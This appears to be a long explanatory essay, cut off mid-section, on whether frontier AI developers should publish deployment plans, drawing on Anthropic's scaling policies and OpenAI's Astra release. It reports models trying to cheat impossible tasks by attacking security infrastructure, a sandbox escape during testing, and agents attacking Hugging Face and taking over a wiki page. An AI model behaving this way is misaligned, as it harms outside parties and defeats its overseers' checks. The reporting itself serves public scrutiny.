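# Should frontier AI developers publish their deployment plans? The moral case and the obstacles to disclosure

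## What would publishing a deployment plan involve?

In a deployment plan, an AI developer sets out what it intends to build, who will use it and when, which safeguards will apply, and what would change or stop the plan. Some researchers and former AI lab staff argue that frontier developers, the companies training AI models at or near the highest capability yet reached, should publish detailed plans. In *What's the short timeline plan* (2025), Marius Hobbhahn asked for detailed plans without the secret parts, so that governments, academics and civil society could criticise and improve them.

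The request arises from what these companies say they are building. OpenAI's *Planning for AGI and beyond* (2023) gives the company's mission as ensuring that artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI systems generally smarter than humans, benefits all of humanity. By November 2026, its chief executive, Sam Altman, and its president, Greg Brockman, were proposing limits on superintelligence, meaning AI that far exceeds the best humans at nearly all cognitive work, in OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future* (2026). Outsiders mainly see finished products. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, guesses in *Training AGI in Secret would be Unsafe and Unethical* (2025) that three to nine months typically pass between when a frontier capability first appears and when it is publicly announced.

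Readers learn little from a company's date for AGI unless the company also defines the term, because definitions vary. *Towards best practices in AGI safety* (2023) uses it for systems that reach or exceed human performance across a wide range of cognitive tasks, and adds that no definition is generally accepted. The AI Futures Project uses a much stricter definition, under which a system must be at least as good as the best human at every cognitive job.

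An earlier version of the proposal came from Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a non-profit that studies risks from advanced AI. In *A challenge for AGI organizations* (2022), they praised OpenAI for publishing its approach to alignment (getting AI systems to do what people intend) and challenged Anthropic and DeepMind to do the same. Yudkowsky's impression was that neither had a plan, even a secret one, so the challenge was to write a plan as well as publish it. They argued that writing a plan down forces a project to put its crucial assumptions in one place, where people can notice inconsistencies and update the plan as information comes in. An alignment plan is narrower than a deployment plan, which also covers who gets to use the systems and for what.

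### From training to withdrawal

The company's choices begin with training, when it runs data through a model and adjusts the weights, the model's learned numbers. It decides when to start a run, how much computing power to use and what would interrupt the work. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) describes a pause in reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) on the company's latest models intended for deployment, after a security incident involving the model-sharing company Hugging Face. According to a TechCrunch report relayed in InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026), Anthropic delayed the pretraining of new advanced models by six weeks and described the decision as independent of any security incident. Someone watching only for new products would not have noticed either decision, except perhaps as a longer wait.

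*AI Behind Closed Doors* (Stix, Pistillo et al., 2025) defines internal deployment as making a system available exclusively to the organisation that develops it. The system may do legal, administrative or scientific work. Internal deployment often begins before training has finished. Anthropic, for example, put several snapshots of Claude Opus 4.6 to provisional internal use during late-stage training, and use widened over time. OpenAI had GPT-4 available internally for six months before releasing it, according to *Internal Deployment in the AI Act* (Pistillo, 2025, updated May 2026). Companies do not have to release the models they use internally, and Pistillo notes that some may never be released.

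External deployment means making a model available to customers, selected testers or the public, and access can be limited at first. AI Lab Watch's *What AI companies should do* recommends deploying more narrowly or cautiously when a plan carries a substantial risk of catastrophic misuse. Companies can also grant limited access for outside scrutiny rather than sales. The AI Futures Project wants them to give at least ten thousand outside researchers closely monitored access to every model still in internal use. A deployment plan would therefore need to state who gets early access and why.

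The public already follows general release. Withdrawal gets less attention, although in 2023 OpenAI called for public standards on when to stop a training run, when to judge a model safe to release and when to pull one from use. A company that has published a model's weights can't take the model back, because anyone who holds them can run it. To keep withdrawal possible, the company therefore has to consider it before release.

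### What a release calendar would miss

Suppose a company finishes a model in January, spends the year using it to write code and run experiments for a successor, and puts the successor on sale in December. A calendar of release dates would list only the successor, even though the January model may have done more than anything else to shape it.

Something like this is already happening. Before June 2026, the total running time of AI agents (models that carry out multi-step tasks with some independence) across OpenAI's research organisation was below total human working time. By mid-August, the organisation was using 3.1 agent-workdays for every workday of human labour. Running time is a poor proxy for progress, and people still did much of the steering, intervening at least once in over half of the successful tasks in the four-to-eight-hour range. But this is still a large and fast-growing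 use of AI to build AI, and publishing release dates would not reveal it.

Stix and colleagues expect the gap to widen. Researchers are the scarcest and most valuable labour in an AI company, so a developer that automates their work can pull further ahead of its rivals and may then prefer to keep its best systems to itself. This is still a prediction about incentives, because companies have kept releasing strong models since the paper was written in April 2025. If it comes true, release dates will become a worse guide to what the leading companies can do just as their capabilities grow.

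The definition of internal deployment matters here too. If it covers only models that nobody outside can use, a developer could release a model in March, use it to generate training data for its successor in April, and report no internal deployment. *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments* (Charnock, Moreno and colleagues, 2026) gives a more useful definition for a deployment plan. It counts any model that does "privileged tasks" inside the laboratory, such as AI research, generating training data, evaluating models, safety research or maintaining core infrastructure, whether or not the public can use it.

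### The contents of a detailed plan

A company that took the proposal seriously would set out:

- its goals: what kind of system it is trying to build, and why
- the capabilities it expects, with rough dates and the tests that would show they had arrived
- internal uses: what work the models will do, how long they will run without a person checking, and what is off limits
- the conditions for opening a model to testers, to customers and to everyone
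- the safeguards at each stage, including the stages before release
- who decides, and who can overrule them
- what would make the company stop, and what would let it start again
- what it would do with the power and profit that a very capable system might bring

Goals and dates are the easiest parts of a plan to supply. In October 2025 Altman announced that OpenAI aimed to build an automated AI research intern by September 2026 and a true automated AI researcher by March 2028, according to MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *OpenAI Sets 2026 Goal for AI Research Intern, Plans $1.4T Compute Push*. When OpenAI declared the intern goal met, it defined the intern as a system that works under a person's direction on clearly specified research tasks, some of which would take a skilled human several days. Without such a definition, nobody could dispute whether the company had met its deadline.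 Goals alone don't amount to a plan. NDTV's *OpenAI Says It Has A Plan To Ensure AI Benefits Everyone* (2026) noted that a company post about spreading the gains from AGI contained no detailed roadmap.

Internal uses go well beyond research. The AI Futures Project imagines the requests a company would get once it had AGI: the legal team wants help defeating lawsuits, the security team wants to surveil the network and identify employees who might be leaking, the communications team wants to beat the company's critics, and the military wants to win the next war. Someone has to allow or refuse each request, and a plan that mentioned only "internal productivity" would leave out these decisions, which outsiders have most reason to care about.

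Published statements tend to be vague about who decides. OpenAI wrote in September 2026 that people still decide whether to scale, pause or deploy systems, but it didn't identify those people. A detailed plan would name the office or committee that makes these decisions and explain whether a board or a public authority could reverse them. Altman and Brockman wrote that society must determine how far superintelligence should exceed human intelligence, but InfoCom points out that they leave open how anyone would enforce the limits and what role governments might have.

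Stopping conditions are harder to write than they look. On 7 August 2026 preliminary evidence that OpenAI's Astra model might have critical cyber capabilities led the company to confine it to higher-security research environments. According to OpenAI's data, the computing power allocated to Astra-class models in the reinforcement-learning work it analysed fell by 59.2 percent in the following week, but the allocation to other classes of model rose by 17.2 percent, enough to offset about 85 percent of the drop. A plan to "pause" a dangerous model could therefore be accurate and still mislead, unless the company also disclosed where the freed computing power would go.

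The last item on the list, what a company would do in its first months with a system able to out-think its competitors, has no close parallel in ordinary product planning. The company could keep the system for internal use, sell access, or hand some of the control to others. AI Lab Watch asks laboratories to have a clear plan for this. In 2023 OpenAI described a cap on the returns its shareholders could earn and a governing non-profit that could override for-profit interests. Those arrangements covered money and formal control but did not specify how the company would use such a system.

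A company can do all this without knowing the future. Yudkowsky and Soares allowed a plan to branch where the company expects to resolve a crucial uncertainty later, and to be vague about sensitive steps. They would not accept a plan to build AGI first and then be conscientious about it.

### Plans without code or weights

Much of the resistance to openness in AI concerns the release of technology, so it matters exactly what a developer would disclose. Philosopher Nick Bostrom's *Strategic Implications of Openness in AI Development* (2017) describes several dimensions of openness, each a matter of degree, so a laboratory can be open in one and closed in another. The table applies these dimensions to a deployment plan.

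| Kind of openness | What outsiders would receive | Part of a deployment plan? |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Science | Algorithms and research findings | No |
| Source code | The programs used to build and run the system | No |
| Data | The material used for training | No |
| Safety techniques | Methods for controlling the system | In outline, to describe safeguards |
| Capabilities | What the systems can do now | Yes |
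| Expectations | What the company thinks they will do, and when | Yes |
| Goals | What the company is trying to achieve | Yes |
| Plans | The steps it intends to take | Yes |
| Governance | Who decides, and under what rules | Yes |

Bostrom worried that openness would tighten the race between developers. He was mainly concerned about openness about science and source code, though he thought openness about capabilities might also contribute. He also thought openness could benefit social planning, but this required openness only about projects' plans and capabilities, not detailed technical information.

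His list has no separate entry for model weights, and publishing a plan would not release them or the code. The AI Futures Project describes a similar compromise, in which the public knows what the latest systems can do and can criticise the people making the decisions, but terrorists still don't have the weights. *Total research transparency would be nice* discusses a far more radical arrangement, in which everyone can see roughly anything that any AI researcher can see, including training code and architecture designs. Objections to that arrangement don't necessarily apply to publishing a plan.

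Bostrom's finer-grained advice applies only if a project can be open about one dimension without revealing much about the others, and sometimes it can't. For example, a date for an unusual capability may hint at the method behind it. That is a reason to make some entries in a plan less precise, which Hobbhahn accepts, as do Yudkowsky and Soares.

### Documents that resemble a plan

Companies and their critics already publish a good deal about the future of AI, but most of it serves a different purpose from a deployment plan.

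A forecast is a statement of what its author expects to happen, whoever causes it. Stix and colleagues quote one from Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, who wrote that AI smarter than almost all humans at almost all things would most likely arrive in 2026 or 2027. Even if he is right, his forecast doesn't disclose what Anthropic would do when that AI arrived. Outsiders can also write plans for the world. The AI Futures Project's *AI 2040* (2026), for example, recommends delaying superintelligence until 2040, but it doesn't reveal what any developer intends.

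A binding commitment, such as a legal cap on shareholders' returns, lets someone else hold the company to its word. Altman's dated research goals are not binding. When he announced them, he said "we may totally fail at this goal". A plan can contain binding commitments, but most of it will be intentions, which the company may revise for good or bad reasons.

Safety frameworks are policies that link dangerous capabilities to the safeguards a developer promises to apply. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Existential Safety Strategy* (2025) describes OpenAI's Preparedness Framework as a commitment to pause development or deployment if the required mitigations cannot adequately address the risks its evaluations identify. Such a framework sets out what the company will do if a model reaches a given capability level. In a deployment plan, the company would state whether it intends to reach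 that level, by what date, and what it wants the model for. Hobbhahn called safety frameworks a great step in the right direction but found them insufficiently detailed.

System cards are reports on a model's tested capabilities, risks and safeguards. They are usually issued at release and mostly cover what has already been done. Anthropic disclosed the internal use of Opus 4.6 snapshots in that model's system card, after the use had happened, whereas a deployment plan would have disclosed it beforehand.

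A safety case is a structured argument, with evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use. AI Lab Watch suggests that laboratories might write one for each planned deployment and show it to external auditors along with the deployment plan. The company has to decide how it will use the model before anyone can argue that the use is safe. A safety case for a customer-service chatbot, for instance, would show very little about the safety of the same model running unsupervised experiments on its successor.

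## What have developers already said publicly about their plans?

OpenAI and Anthropic have each published something on most of the items on that list. Neither has put it all in one place, so a reader has to piece it together from policies, blog posts, system cards and essays, some of which the companies later revised.

### The early plans

OpenAI's 2022 approach to alignment, which prompted Yudkowsky and Soares' challenge, was a research plan. The company would train models with human feedback, train models to help people evaluate other models' work, and eventually have AI do alignment research itself. *Planning for AGI and beyond*, published the following year, also discussed governance, profit caps and public standards. But OpenAI put off much of the caution until later, writing, for example, that at some point it might be important to get independent review before starting to train new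 systems.

Astral Codex Ten, in *OpenAI's "Planning For AGI And Beyond"*, compared OpenAI's plan to an oil company promising to do everything environmentalists want once climate change becomes a real threat. Even if the promise is sincere, it depends on there being a single, noticeable moment when the threat begins, and on that moment still being ahead. The newsletter granted that waiting is easier to defend in AI than in oil, since an early chatbot may do no harm while a much later system could do a great deal. People worried about AI reply that building harmless chatbots uses up the time left to prepare for dangerous systems.

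The objection holds against any plan without a trigger. A developer can reasonably delay a burdensome precaution, but outsiders need to know what observation would end the delay.

### Anthropic's withdrawn pledge

Anthropic did publish a condition under which it would delay a model. Its Responsible Scaling Policy of September 2023 was the first safety framework from any AI company, according to *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis from the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), which counts 11 companies that have since adopted similar ones. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) describes the policy as a public commitment not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm without measures to "keep risks below acceptable levels". People could argue about what "acceptable" meant, but they knew Anthropic was supposed to wait if the measures weren't ready.

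Anthropic replaced its 2025 policy with *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026) on 24 February 2026. Anthropic would no longer stop developing a model it had classed as dangerous if a competitor had already released a comparable or better one, according to The Indian Express' *Anthropic revises AI safety pledge as competition heats up*. Under the 2025 policy, outsiders could expect the company to hold back such a model if it hadn't finished protecting it. To predict this under the new policy, they would also need to know what Anthropic's rivals had released and whether Anthropic judged those models to be as good as its own.

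Anthropic attributed the change to the speed of AI development and the lack of consensus on federal regulation. Holden Karnofsky, who joined the company after it made the original commitments, argued that specific commitments had been the wrong strategy and that aspirational goals would work better. In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, the AI commentator Zvi Mowshowitz thanked Anthropic for announcing the change in advance, but he considered it a broken promise that many people had relied on. He expected it to make coordination harder among laboratories and between laboratories and governments. GovAI thought it better, on balance, for a company to be honest about its constraints than to retain commitments it wouldn't follow, but worried that other companies would use the update as an excuse to weaken their own commitments.

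These reactions are compatible. After February, readers had a more accurate account of what Anthropic would do, but they had also learned that Anthropic could rewrite its account, including the new version, when competition made it hard to follow.

### Safety goals with dates

Version 3.0 also requires Anthropic to publish a Frontier Safety Roadmap, which sets out its risk-reduction plans for security, alignment, safeguards and policy. Regular risk reports accompany it. Mowshowitz called the new policy "a plan of action, not a set of commitments", because Anthropic can change the contents at any time. A plan of action is still useful to readers who want to know what a company intends, provided that the plan is specific.

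Some of the goals are very specific. In February 2026 Anthropic committed to building an internal method for finding jailbreaks, which are prompts that get a model past its safeguards. The method had to match or beat the combined findings of everyone in its bug bounty programme, in which hundreds of outsiders can earn rewards for finding such prompts, and Anthropic would write a report comparing the two sets of findings. It had "moderate confidence" of meeting its deadline of 1 January 2027. According to Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates*, it built an automated system, compared it with the bounties it ran between 20 April and 11 September, and completed the goal on 6 October.

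An outsider can follow this from start to finish, because Anthropic set the test before it knew the result and kept the original wording in a public archive. But Anthropic also judged the result itself, so someone who doubted the comparison would need the report or access to the system to check it.

Outsiders learned much less from another goal, which was to write an internal report on how changes to Anthropic's data-retention policies could improve its safeguards. Anthropic sent the report to its leadership on 29 March 2026 and recorded the goal as complete on 2 April, so outsiders learned that the report existed. Anthropic also gave itself six weeks from the report's completion to publish a follow-up goal or announce that there wouldn't be one.

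Anthropic redacts parts of its public roadmap but shares the full version with all its full-time employees, its board and its Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body that elects some of the company's directors. Employees can therefore compare the two versions, which is a modest check on misleading redactions.

Anthropic has also been more specific than OpenAI about who decides. Mowshowitz identifies the points in version 3.0 where senior executives, the board and the Trust can veto major advances in capability. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, has sections on the review a model goes through before internal deployment and on how the report covers unreleased models. It refers to one model only as "Model 2". Readers can learn that this model exists and that Anthropic has assessed it, but not what it will become.

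Anthropic has kept changing the policy and roadmap. It had published *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) by 8 July. On 19 October it added a plan to produce a policy framework on the pace of AI development by 15 January 2027, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Plans AI Development Pace Framework by Jan. 15, 2027* (2026).

The roadmap is about reducing risk, so readers have had to look elsewhere for the timing of new models. Amodei supplied some of it in November 2026, when he announced the six-week delay to pretraining. Mathur's *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January* reports that the delay moved work on Anthropic's next frontier model from November to January, and that more than 100 additional employees were moving to safety projects. Amodei considered the delay substantial in an industry where only a few months often separate the leading American companies.

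Amodei's statements about Anthropic's plans need careful reading because he mixes them with proposals for everyone else. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) outlines five principles for legislation that he wants governments to adopt, and also reports that Anthropic has begun working with embedded evaluators, outsiders with access similar to an employee's. Anthropic made a similar distinction in the registration document for its stock-market flotation, where it wrote that the call to pace the frontier "does not describe our own model development or release timelines" (quoted in Mowshowitz, *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*).

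### The path to Astra

OpenAI came closer to publishing a deployment plan in the weeks before it released Astra, because it described what it would do with a particular model.

When OpenAI announced on 7 August 2026 that Astra might meet the Critical cyber threshold in its Preparedness Framework, it also told the White House that it planned to delay the release, according to Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026). Axios said this might be the first time a frontier laboratory had committed to slowing one of its own models over cyber concerns. On 18 August, OpenAI wrote in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) that rapid progress in its internal research had made stronger safeguards more urgent at every stage of training.

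The fullest account followed on 1 September in OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026). By then the company had concluded that Astra did meet the threshold. A model reaches Critical if it satisfies either of two conditions:

- without human help, it can find previously unknown flaws of every severity in many well-protected real-world systems, and build working attacks on them
- given only a high-level goal, it can devise and carry out a new kind of cyberattack, from beginning to end, against a well-protected target.

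OpenAI published some of the evidence. Astra scored 100 percent on ExploitBench, a test of whether a model can turn known flaws into working attacks. Because those flaws might have been in Astra's training data, OpenAI built a second test from 20 serious flaws disclosed more recently. During that test, Astra found and exploited two previously unreported flaws. In expert-led assessments, it also broke out of a browser's protective sandbox and ran commands on the underlying machine.

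OpenAI planned to make Astra generally available "soon", with safeguards that it expected to block more legitimate work than it ultimately wanted. For advanced cybersecurity work, it would give access first to a small group of testers, then to more defenders through a programme named Daybreak Blue.

The company also reported how well some of the safeguards worked. In tests that used jailbreaks to seek forbidden cyber assistance, Astra refused 91.5 percent of requests, compared with 59 percent for its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI would apply stricter limits to accounts it considered higher risk. It would also monitor Astra's reasoning and actions for unauthorised behaviour, using monitors that could stop a task. In other tests, OpenAI gave models extremely hard or impossible tasks on which they could cheat by attacking the surrounding security infrastructure. GPT-5.6 Sol, without its production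 safeguards, tried this in 56 percent of tests, while Astra never did.

OpenAI has disclosed much of what a detailed plan would contain. It described a capability threshold and the evidence for it, the order in which people would get access, the safeguards, and the state of its training. It had restarted a large reinforcement-learning run on 28 August while holding back some smaller experimental ones.

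OpenAI didn't give a release date or disclose how many testers there would be, how it would choose them, or what would have to happen before Daybreak Blue expanded. It restarted the large run after putting new safety and security requirements in place, but it didn't publish those requirements or say who had judged that the run met them. It left further detail on alignment and safeguard testing for the system card.

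*Path to Astra* also covers only Astra. It does not mention another unreleased model that, according to Fortune (2026), played a key role in the Hugging Face attack. Fortune reported that OpenAI had not publicly named this model and had since deactivated it. A company can describe the model it is about to sell in detail while outsiders know almost nothing about the others it is running.

The release that was due "soon" began two days later. OpenAI started releasing Astra on 3 September, at first to businesses so that they could address vulnerabilities, according to Semafor's *OpenAI begins phased rollout of GPT-6 Astra model* (2026). The general restriction was brief, and Simon Willison's *GPT‑6 Astra* (2026) quotes the company's announcement that all ChatGPT Plus, Pro, Business and Enterprise users would get the model "over the coming days". The advanced cyber features had a longer staged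 release.

Outsiders therefore had two days to examine OpenAI's safety claims before the rollout began, without the system card, which OpenAI published on release day. On 9 September, after the rollout had begun, the company revised the card's section on alignment. According to the change log in OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), it clarified how the cheating test related to Astra's training and to the Hugging Face incident, and added that an absence of observed failures doesn't establish that a model is reliable in other settings. *Path to Astra* had reported on 1 September that Astra never cheated, and the caveat matters for that finding because a model can learn to pass a particular kind of test without becoming equally trustworthy elsewhere.

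OpenAI's training plans also changed in September. It reported the restart of its large run on September 1, but later that month it paused training and evaluation of its most capable models to do safety and security work. In November, OpenAI disclosed that the pause had done real harm to its competitive position.

Stopping again may have been the right decision, and a good plan changes in response to new evidence. But *Path to Astra* gave readers little to help them anticipate that decision. OpenAI had written of "a willingness to slow down when those protections are not sufficient", without saying what would make them insufficient.

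### The automated researcher

OpenAI has kept its March 2028 target for an automated AI researcher since autumn 2025, but accounts differ on what it expects to have by then. The Information reported that OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, originally predicted systems that could do more advanced research than an intern. In June 2026, when OpenAI listed the automated researcher among its three main goals, TechRadar described the March 2028 estimate as AI systems doing a significant portion of OpenAI's research alongside its staff. In September, OpenAI described a researcher working under human supervision, while Fortune (2026) described a system that could set its own research questions.

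One system could eventually fit all of these descriptions, but it might fit some years before others. For example, AI could carry out most of a laboratory's experiments while people still chose every question. If OpenAI announces success in March 2028, outsiders will need to know which description it used and how much supervision the system still needs.

*Research acceleration* gives more detail about the present than about 2028. By mid-August 2026, the median researcher, ranked by use of AI agents, was using more than $600 of computing a day at the prices OpenAI charges customers, and the researcher at the 90th percentile was using more than $7,000. High-level planning was still a minimal fraction of the agents' output, which fits OpenAI's claim that people set the direction. The number of experiments per researcher had also risen, but OpenAI acknowledged that an increase in available computing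 power complicates the comparison.

OpenAI was candid but vague about what comes after the automated researcher. It wrote that it doesn't yet know how to get safely to full recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems develop their successors without human involvement. It said that whether to pursue this rapidly should depend on keeping human control and on informed democratic choices, and that it would slow or stop if it found that continuing posed an unacceptable risk. OpenAI gave a date for the automated researcher, but neither a date nor a measurable test for the safety work that is supposed to keep up with it.

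OpenAI also argued that the law should require companies to publicly track their progress towards recursive self-improvement. It said it would keep doing so voluntarily, subject to protecting "security and proprietary information". Readers have some reason to want more than voluntary reports. Fortune reported that, at about the time OpenAI published these figures, evidence emerged that a swarm of its agents had taken over a German wiki page and that the company had failed to disclose the incident.

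### The perplexity series

In OpenAI's *Perplexity and Intelligence*, Pachocki gave the perplexity of the company's models from GPT-3.5 onwards. According to the Hindustan Times' *OpenAI reveals internal pretraining metrics, wants an AI speed limit*, OpenAI published these figures on 22 November 2026, and laboratories typically treat them as a trade secret.

Perplexity measures how well a model predicts text. A language model processes text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and gives each possible next token a probability. To score it, researchers take text that they kept out of its training and look up the probability the model gave to each token that actually came next. They then average the logarithms of those probabilities and reverse the sign:

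log-perplexity = −(1/N) × Σ log p(token *i* | the tokens before it)

where N is the number of tokens. Perplexity itself is the exponential of this figure. A model that always gave the correct token a probability of one half would have a perplexity of 2, as though it were guessing between two equally likely options each time. Lower scores mean better predictions, and a perfect predictor would have a log-perplexity of zero.

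OpenAI measured its models on a held-out part of its own code. The table gives Pachocki's approximate figures and the perplexities they imply if he used natural logarithms, as is usual.

| Model or range | Log-perplexity | Perplexity | Capabilities Pachocki associates with it |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-3.5 | 0.99 | 2.7 | Fluent conversation |
| GPT-4 | 0.91 | 2.5 | Productive step-by-step reasoning |
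| Recent models | Below 0.8 | Below about 2.2 | Major advances in cybersecurity and mathematics |
| The model that began solving open mathematics problems | 0.76 | 2.1 | Groundbreaking mathematical results |
| Range still to come | 0.68 to 0.70 | 2.0 | "Further transformative capabilities", which he can't specify |

Mowshowitz notes that the series shows a large improvement between GPT-5.2 and GPT-6.2, then a further gap to OpenAI's next internal model. The public and OpenAI's competitors could therefore see that the company already had a better base model, and roughly how much better. Pachocki attributed most of the steep progress in 2026 to long-term research and investment in computing, and a smaller part to automation, though AI had contributed meaningfully to the design of the most recent models. He thought a rush of fundamental advances in pretraining was conceivable as soon as 2027.

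But the series doesn't show when OpenAI will release a model, who will use it internally, or what for. It is also an incomplete guide to capability. GPT-4 and GPT-5.2 have similar scores even though they are nearly three years apart, and OpenAI's models improved greatly in that time through reasoning and other training after pretraining. One weakness of the measure that Pachocki lists is that step-by-step reasoning makes a model far more capable without improving its perplexity. A company could therefore stay within a perplexity limit and still build a much more powerful model.

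Lower scores are harder to interpret. Some text is unpredictable, so no model can reach zero, and nobody knows the lowest possible score. Near that minimum, a tiny improvement in the score could correspond to a large jump in ability. Mowshowitz reports that the researcher Toby Ord is concerned that the shape of the curve may be an artefact of measurement, and that OpenAI acknowledges it had little held-out text. Mowshowitz thinks an artefact is possible but unlikely.

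Comparing models from different companies is even harder, because companies divide text into tokens differently and test on different material. Microsoft made such a comparison by using OpenAI's test set, with permission, and the same tokens. Its MAI-2 base model scored 0.819, close to the base model of GPT-5.6 Sol. Mustafa Suleyman, who announced the result, called the comparison a special case and suggested that laboratories might need to score models per byte of text rather than per token.

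Anthropic had not published equivalent figures when Mowshowitz wrote. He thought securities law might explain the silence, since the company was in a restricted period after its flotation until 14 December, and investors could ask why the prospectus had omitted the figures. Nathan Calvin, whom he quotes, argued that OpenAI's decision to publish proves the numbers can't be very sensitive commercially. That goes too far, because Pachocki wrote that publishing does give competitors a clearer picture of OpenAI's position, but that the need for shared safety measures outweighed this.

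On 30 November Altman and Brockman followed with a post explaining why OpenAI had published the series "despite its competitive sensitivity". They wanted developers to revise the proposed limits on superintelligence as safety techniques and human abilities improve. They also wanted developers to have to demonstrate sufficient safeguards before passing each of a series of capability thresholds, which perplexity and other evaluations would help define. They proposed that the test for the first threshold be monitorability, or how well people can tell what a model is doing and why. Pachocki had suggested one concrete milestone, a successor to the current method of monitoring a model by reading its written reasoning.

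This is much more definite than the "at some point" OpenAI wrote in 2023, since the company has now named a measure and a kind of evidence. But Pachocki didn't say where on the scale the first limit should fall or give a date, as PYMNTS's *OpenAI Pitches Perplexity Score to Set AI Safety Limits* pointed out, and the later post didn't supply either. Both texts describe standards for the whole industry. Altman and Brockman wrote that they would rather never build superintelligence than surrender human control by building it, but they didn't commit OpenAI to observing a numerical limit if its rivals refused.

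### What a reader could do with the published versions

A hospital's head of security could have used *Path to Astra*, which gave only two days' notice that a model able to find unknown flaws in well-protected systems was about to go on wide release. An employee or investor could have seen from Anthropic's February policy that the company had stopped promising to wait. Anyone can check a goal that has a date and a stated test. Because Anthropic set a date for its jailbreak-finding system, readers can tell that the completion it claims came almost three months early.

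Comparing versions of a document is often more informative than reading any single one. Comparing Anthropic's 2025 and 2026 policies makes it obvious that the company withdrew its pledge, and the later caveats about Astra's alignment are easy to find because OpenAI kept a change log. Without an archive, a company could quietly replace an embarrassing promise, and later readers would not know the promise had existed.

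For several items on the list, readers have little or nothing to compare. *Research acceleration* covers how much researchers use agents but doesn't list forbidden internal uses, so a reader can't tell whether OpenAI would let its legal or communications staff use a very capable system against the company's critics. In *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, Mowshowitz relays Calvin's complaint that Anthropic's separate compliance framework has no binding provisions on internal deployment. OpenAI's 2026 posts on Astra, research and perplexity don't explain what the company would do with the power that a decisive lead might bring.

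Disclosure can't fill every gap, because some of the plans may not exist. In October 2026 Anthropic published a Public Benefit Report whose first objective is that "the technical problems of AI safety are solved". A month earlier Evan Hubinger, a team lead at the company, had said on social media, speaking for himself, that "we do not yet have a plan to solve alignment for superintelligence" and that Anthropic was not clearly on track to have one (Davis, *The Technical Problems of AI Safety are Solved*). If he is right, the most informative thing Anthropic could publish on that objective is an official statement that it has no such plan yet, with an account of what it will do in the meantime.

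## Do developers owe the public their plans?

OpenAI and Anthropic could publish more of their plans than they do, but that doesn't mean they have a duty to. Most companies keep most of their plans private, and few people think this is wrong. Anyone who believes AI developers have a duty to publish has to explain why they differ from other companies.

The philosopher Sissela Bok would have put the burden of proof in roughly the same place. In a passage from *Secrets* (1982) that Lee quotes in *Bok*, she presumes that lying is wrong unless someone can justify it, but she makes no such presumption about secrecy, which she defines as intentionally keeping information from someone. In another passage Lee quotes, she includes plans and property among the things people need some control over to stay sane and free.

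Only part of this defence applies to a company, because Bok was writing about human beings and a company has no sanity to protect. Even for individuals, she supported only partial control over personal matters, because full control would mean ignoring those harmed by other people's secrets. Time's *The Public Life of Secrecy* quotes the opening of her book, where she writes that secrecy confers power and that people use it "to oppress and exclude". On this view, a developer may keep its plans secret until someone shows that doing so wrongs other people. There are four main arguments that it does, and each would require a company to publish something different.

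### Notice to people at risk

The simplest argument is about danger:

1. Anyone who knowingly exposes other people to a serious risk owes them notice of it and reasons for imposing it.
2. Frontier developers knowingly expose the public to serious risks.
3. So frontier developers owe the public notice of those risks and their reasons for imposing them.

In *Principles for the AGI Race*, Saunders, a former OpenAI researcher, defends a stricter principle than the first premise. He thinks nobody should impose significant risks on others without overwhelming evidence of a net benefit. If a company calculated that the benefits were 1.1 times the costs, a small error could reverse the result, so he suggests a ratio of ten might be enough if the company is confident it hasn't made a tenfold mistake. He also wants independent people to review the calculation. Someone could reject all of this and still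 accept that people should know about the risks others impose on them.

Developers have largely conceded the second premise. OpenAI wrote in 2023 that AGI would come with "serious risk of misuse, drastic accidents, and societal disruption". Some of the danger comes before release. In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing attacked Hugging Face. The model involved was unreleased, so a product announcement or a system card issued at release would have come too late to warn Hugging Face.

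Website maintainers, such as those of the German wiki where OpenAI's agents took over a page, need prompt notice of an incident to repair the damage. They also need to know beforehand that someone is running agents capable of causing such damage, so that they can prevent it.

A general duty to notify people before putting them at risk would be unworkable, because almost everything people do carries some risk for someone else. Drivers, for example, expose pedestrians to a risk of death every day without notifying them. Developers could add that nobody knows how large the risks from AI are. A company that sincerely believes its systems are safe would then have no risk to announce.

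The comparison with driving helps developers less than it seems to, because pedestrians know about cars, most of them benefit from them, and governments license drivers and publish the rules of the road. Residents would feel differently about a company that tested an experimental vehicle on their streets without telling them. People outside an AI company usually don't know which models it is running, and few impose any comparable risk on the company.

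Disagreement about the size of the risk is a reason to let other people examine the evidence. Saunders ranks the kinds of evidence a developer might have that a system is safe. A mathematical proof would be best, but he thinks it is impossible for AI. A realistic high standard would be a safety case that the scientific community broadly accepts, combined with testing. An argument that nobody independent has examined ranks second to last, below one in which independent reviewers have found serious holes. Last is a general impression that the system seems fine. His ranking makes a company's private confidence a poor excuse for giving no notice, though it doesn't by itself require publication, because a company could get independent review from confidential auditors.

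This argument mainly supports disclosing risks. People who live beside a chemical plant should know what could leak and what to do if it does, but they have no similar right to know the plant's sales targets. Likewise, a developer would have to disclose that it was running agents able to attack outside systems, and describe the safeguards, but not announce the launch date of a shopping assistant. The duty also covers internal deployment whenever it endangers people outside the company.

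### Reasons for building at all

A company that believes its product could be catastrophic has to explain why it is building the product anyway, which is harder than warning about the danger.

Critics of the AI labs have drafted a short statement that a company could publish. In it, the company would acknowledge that it is trying to build AGI and that this is very dangerous and could cause human extinction. It would describe the specific circumstances that make it feel it has to go ahead, and say that it wishes it didn't have to but believes doing so makes extinction less likely. It would also name verifiable observations that would lead it to strongly consider stopping.

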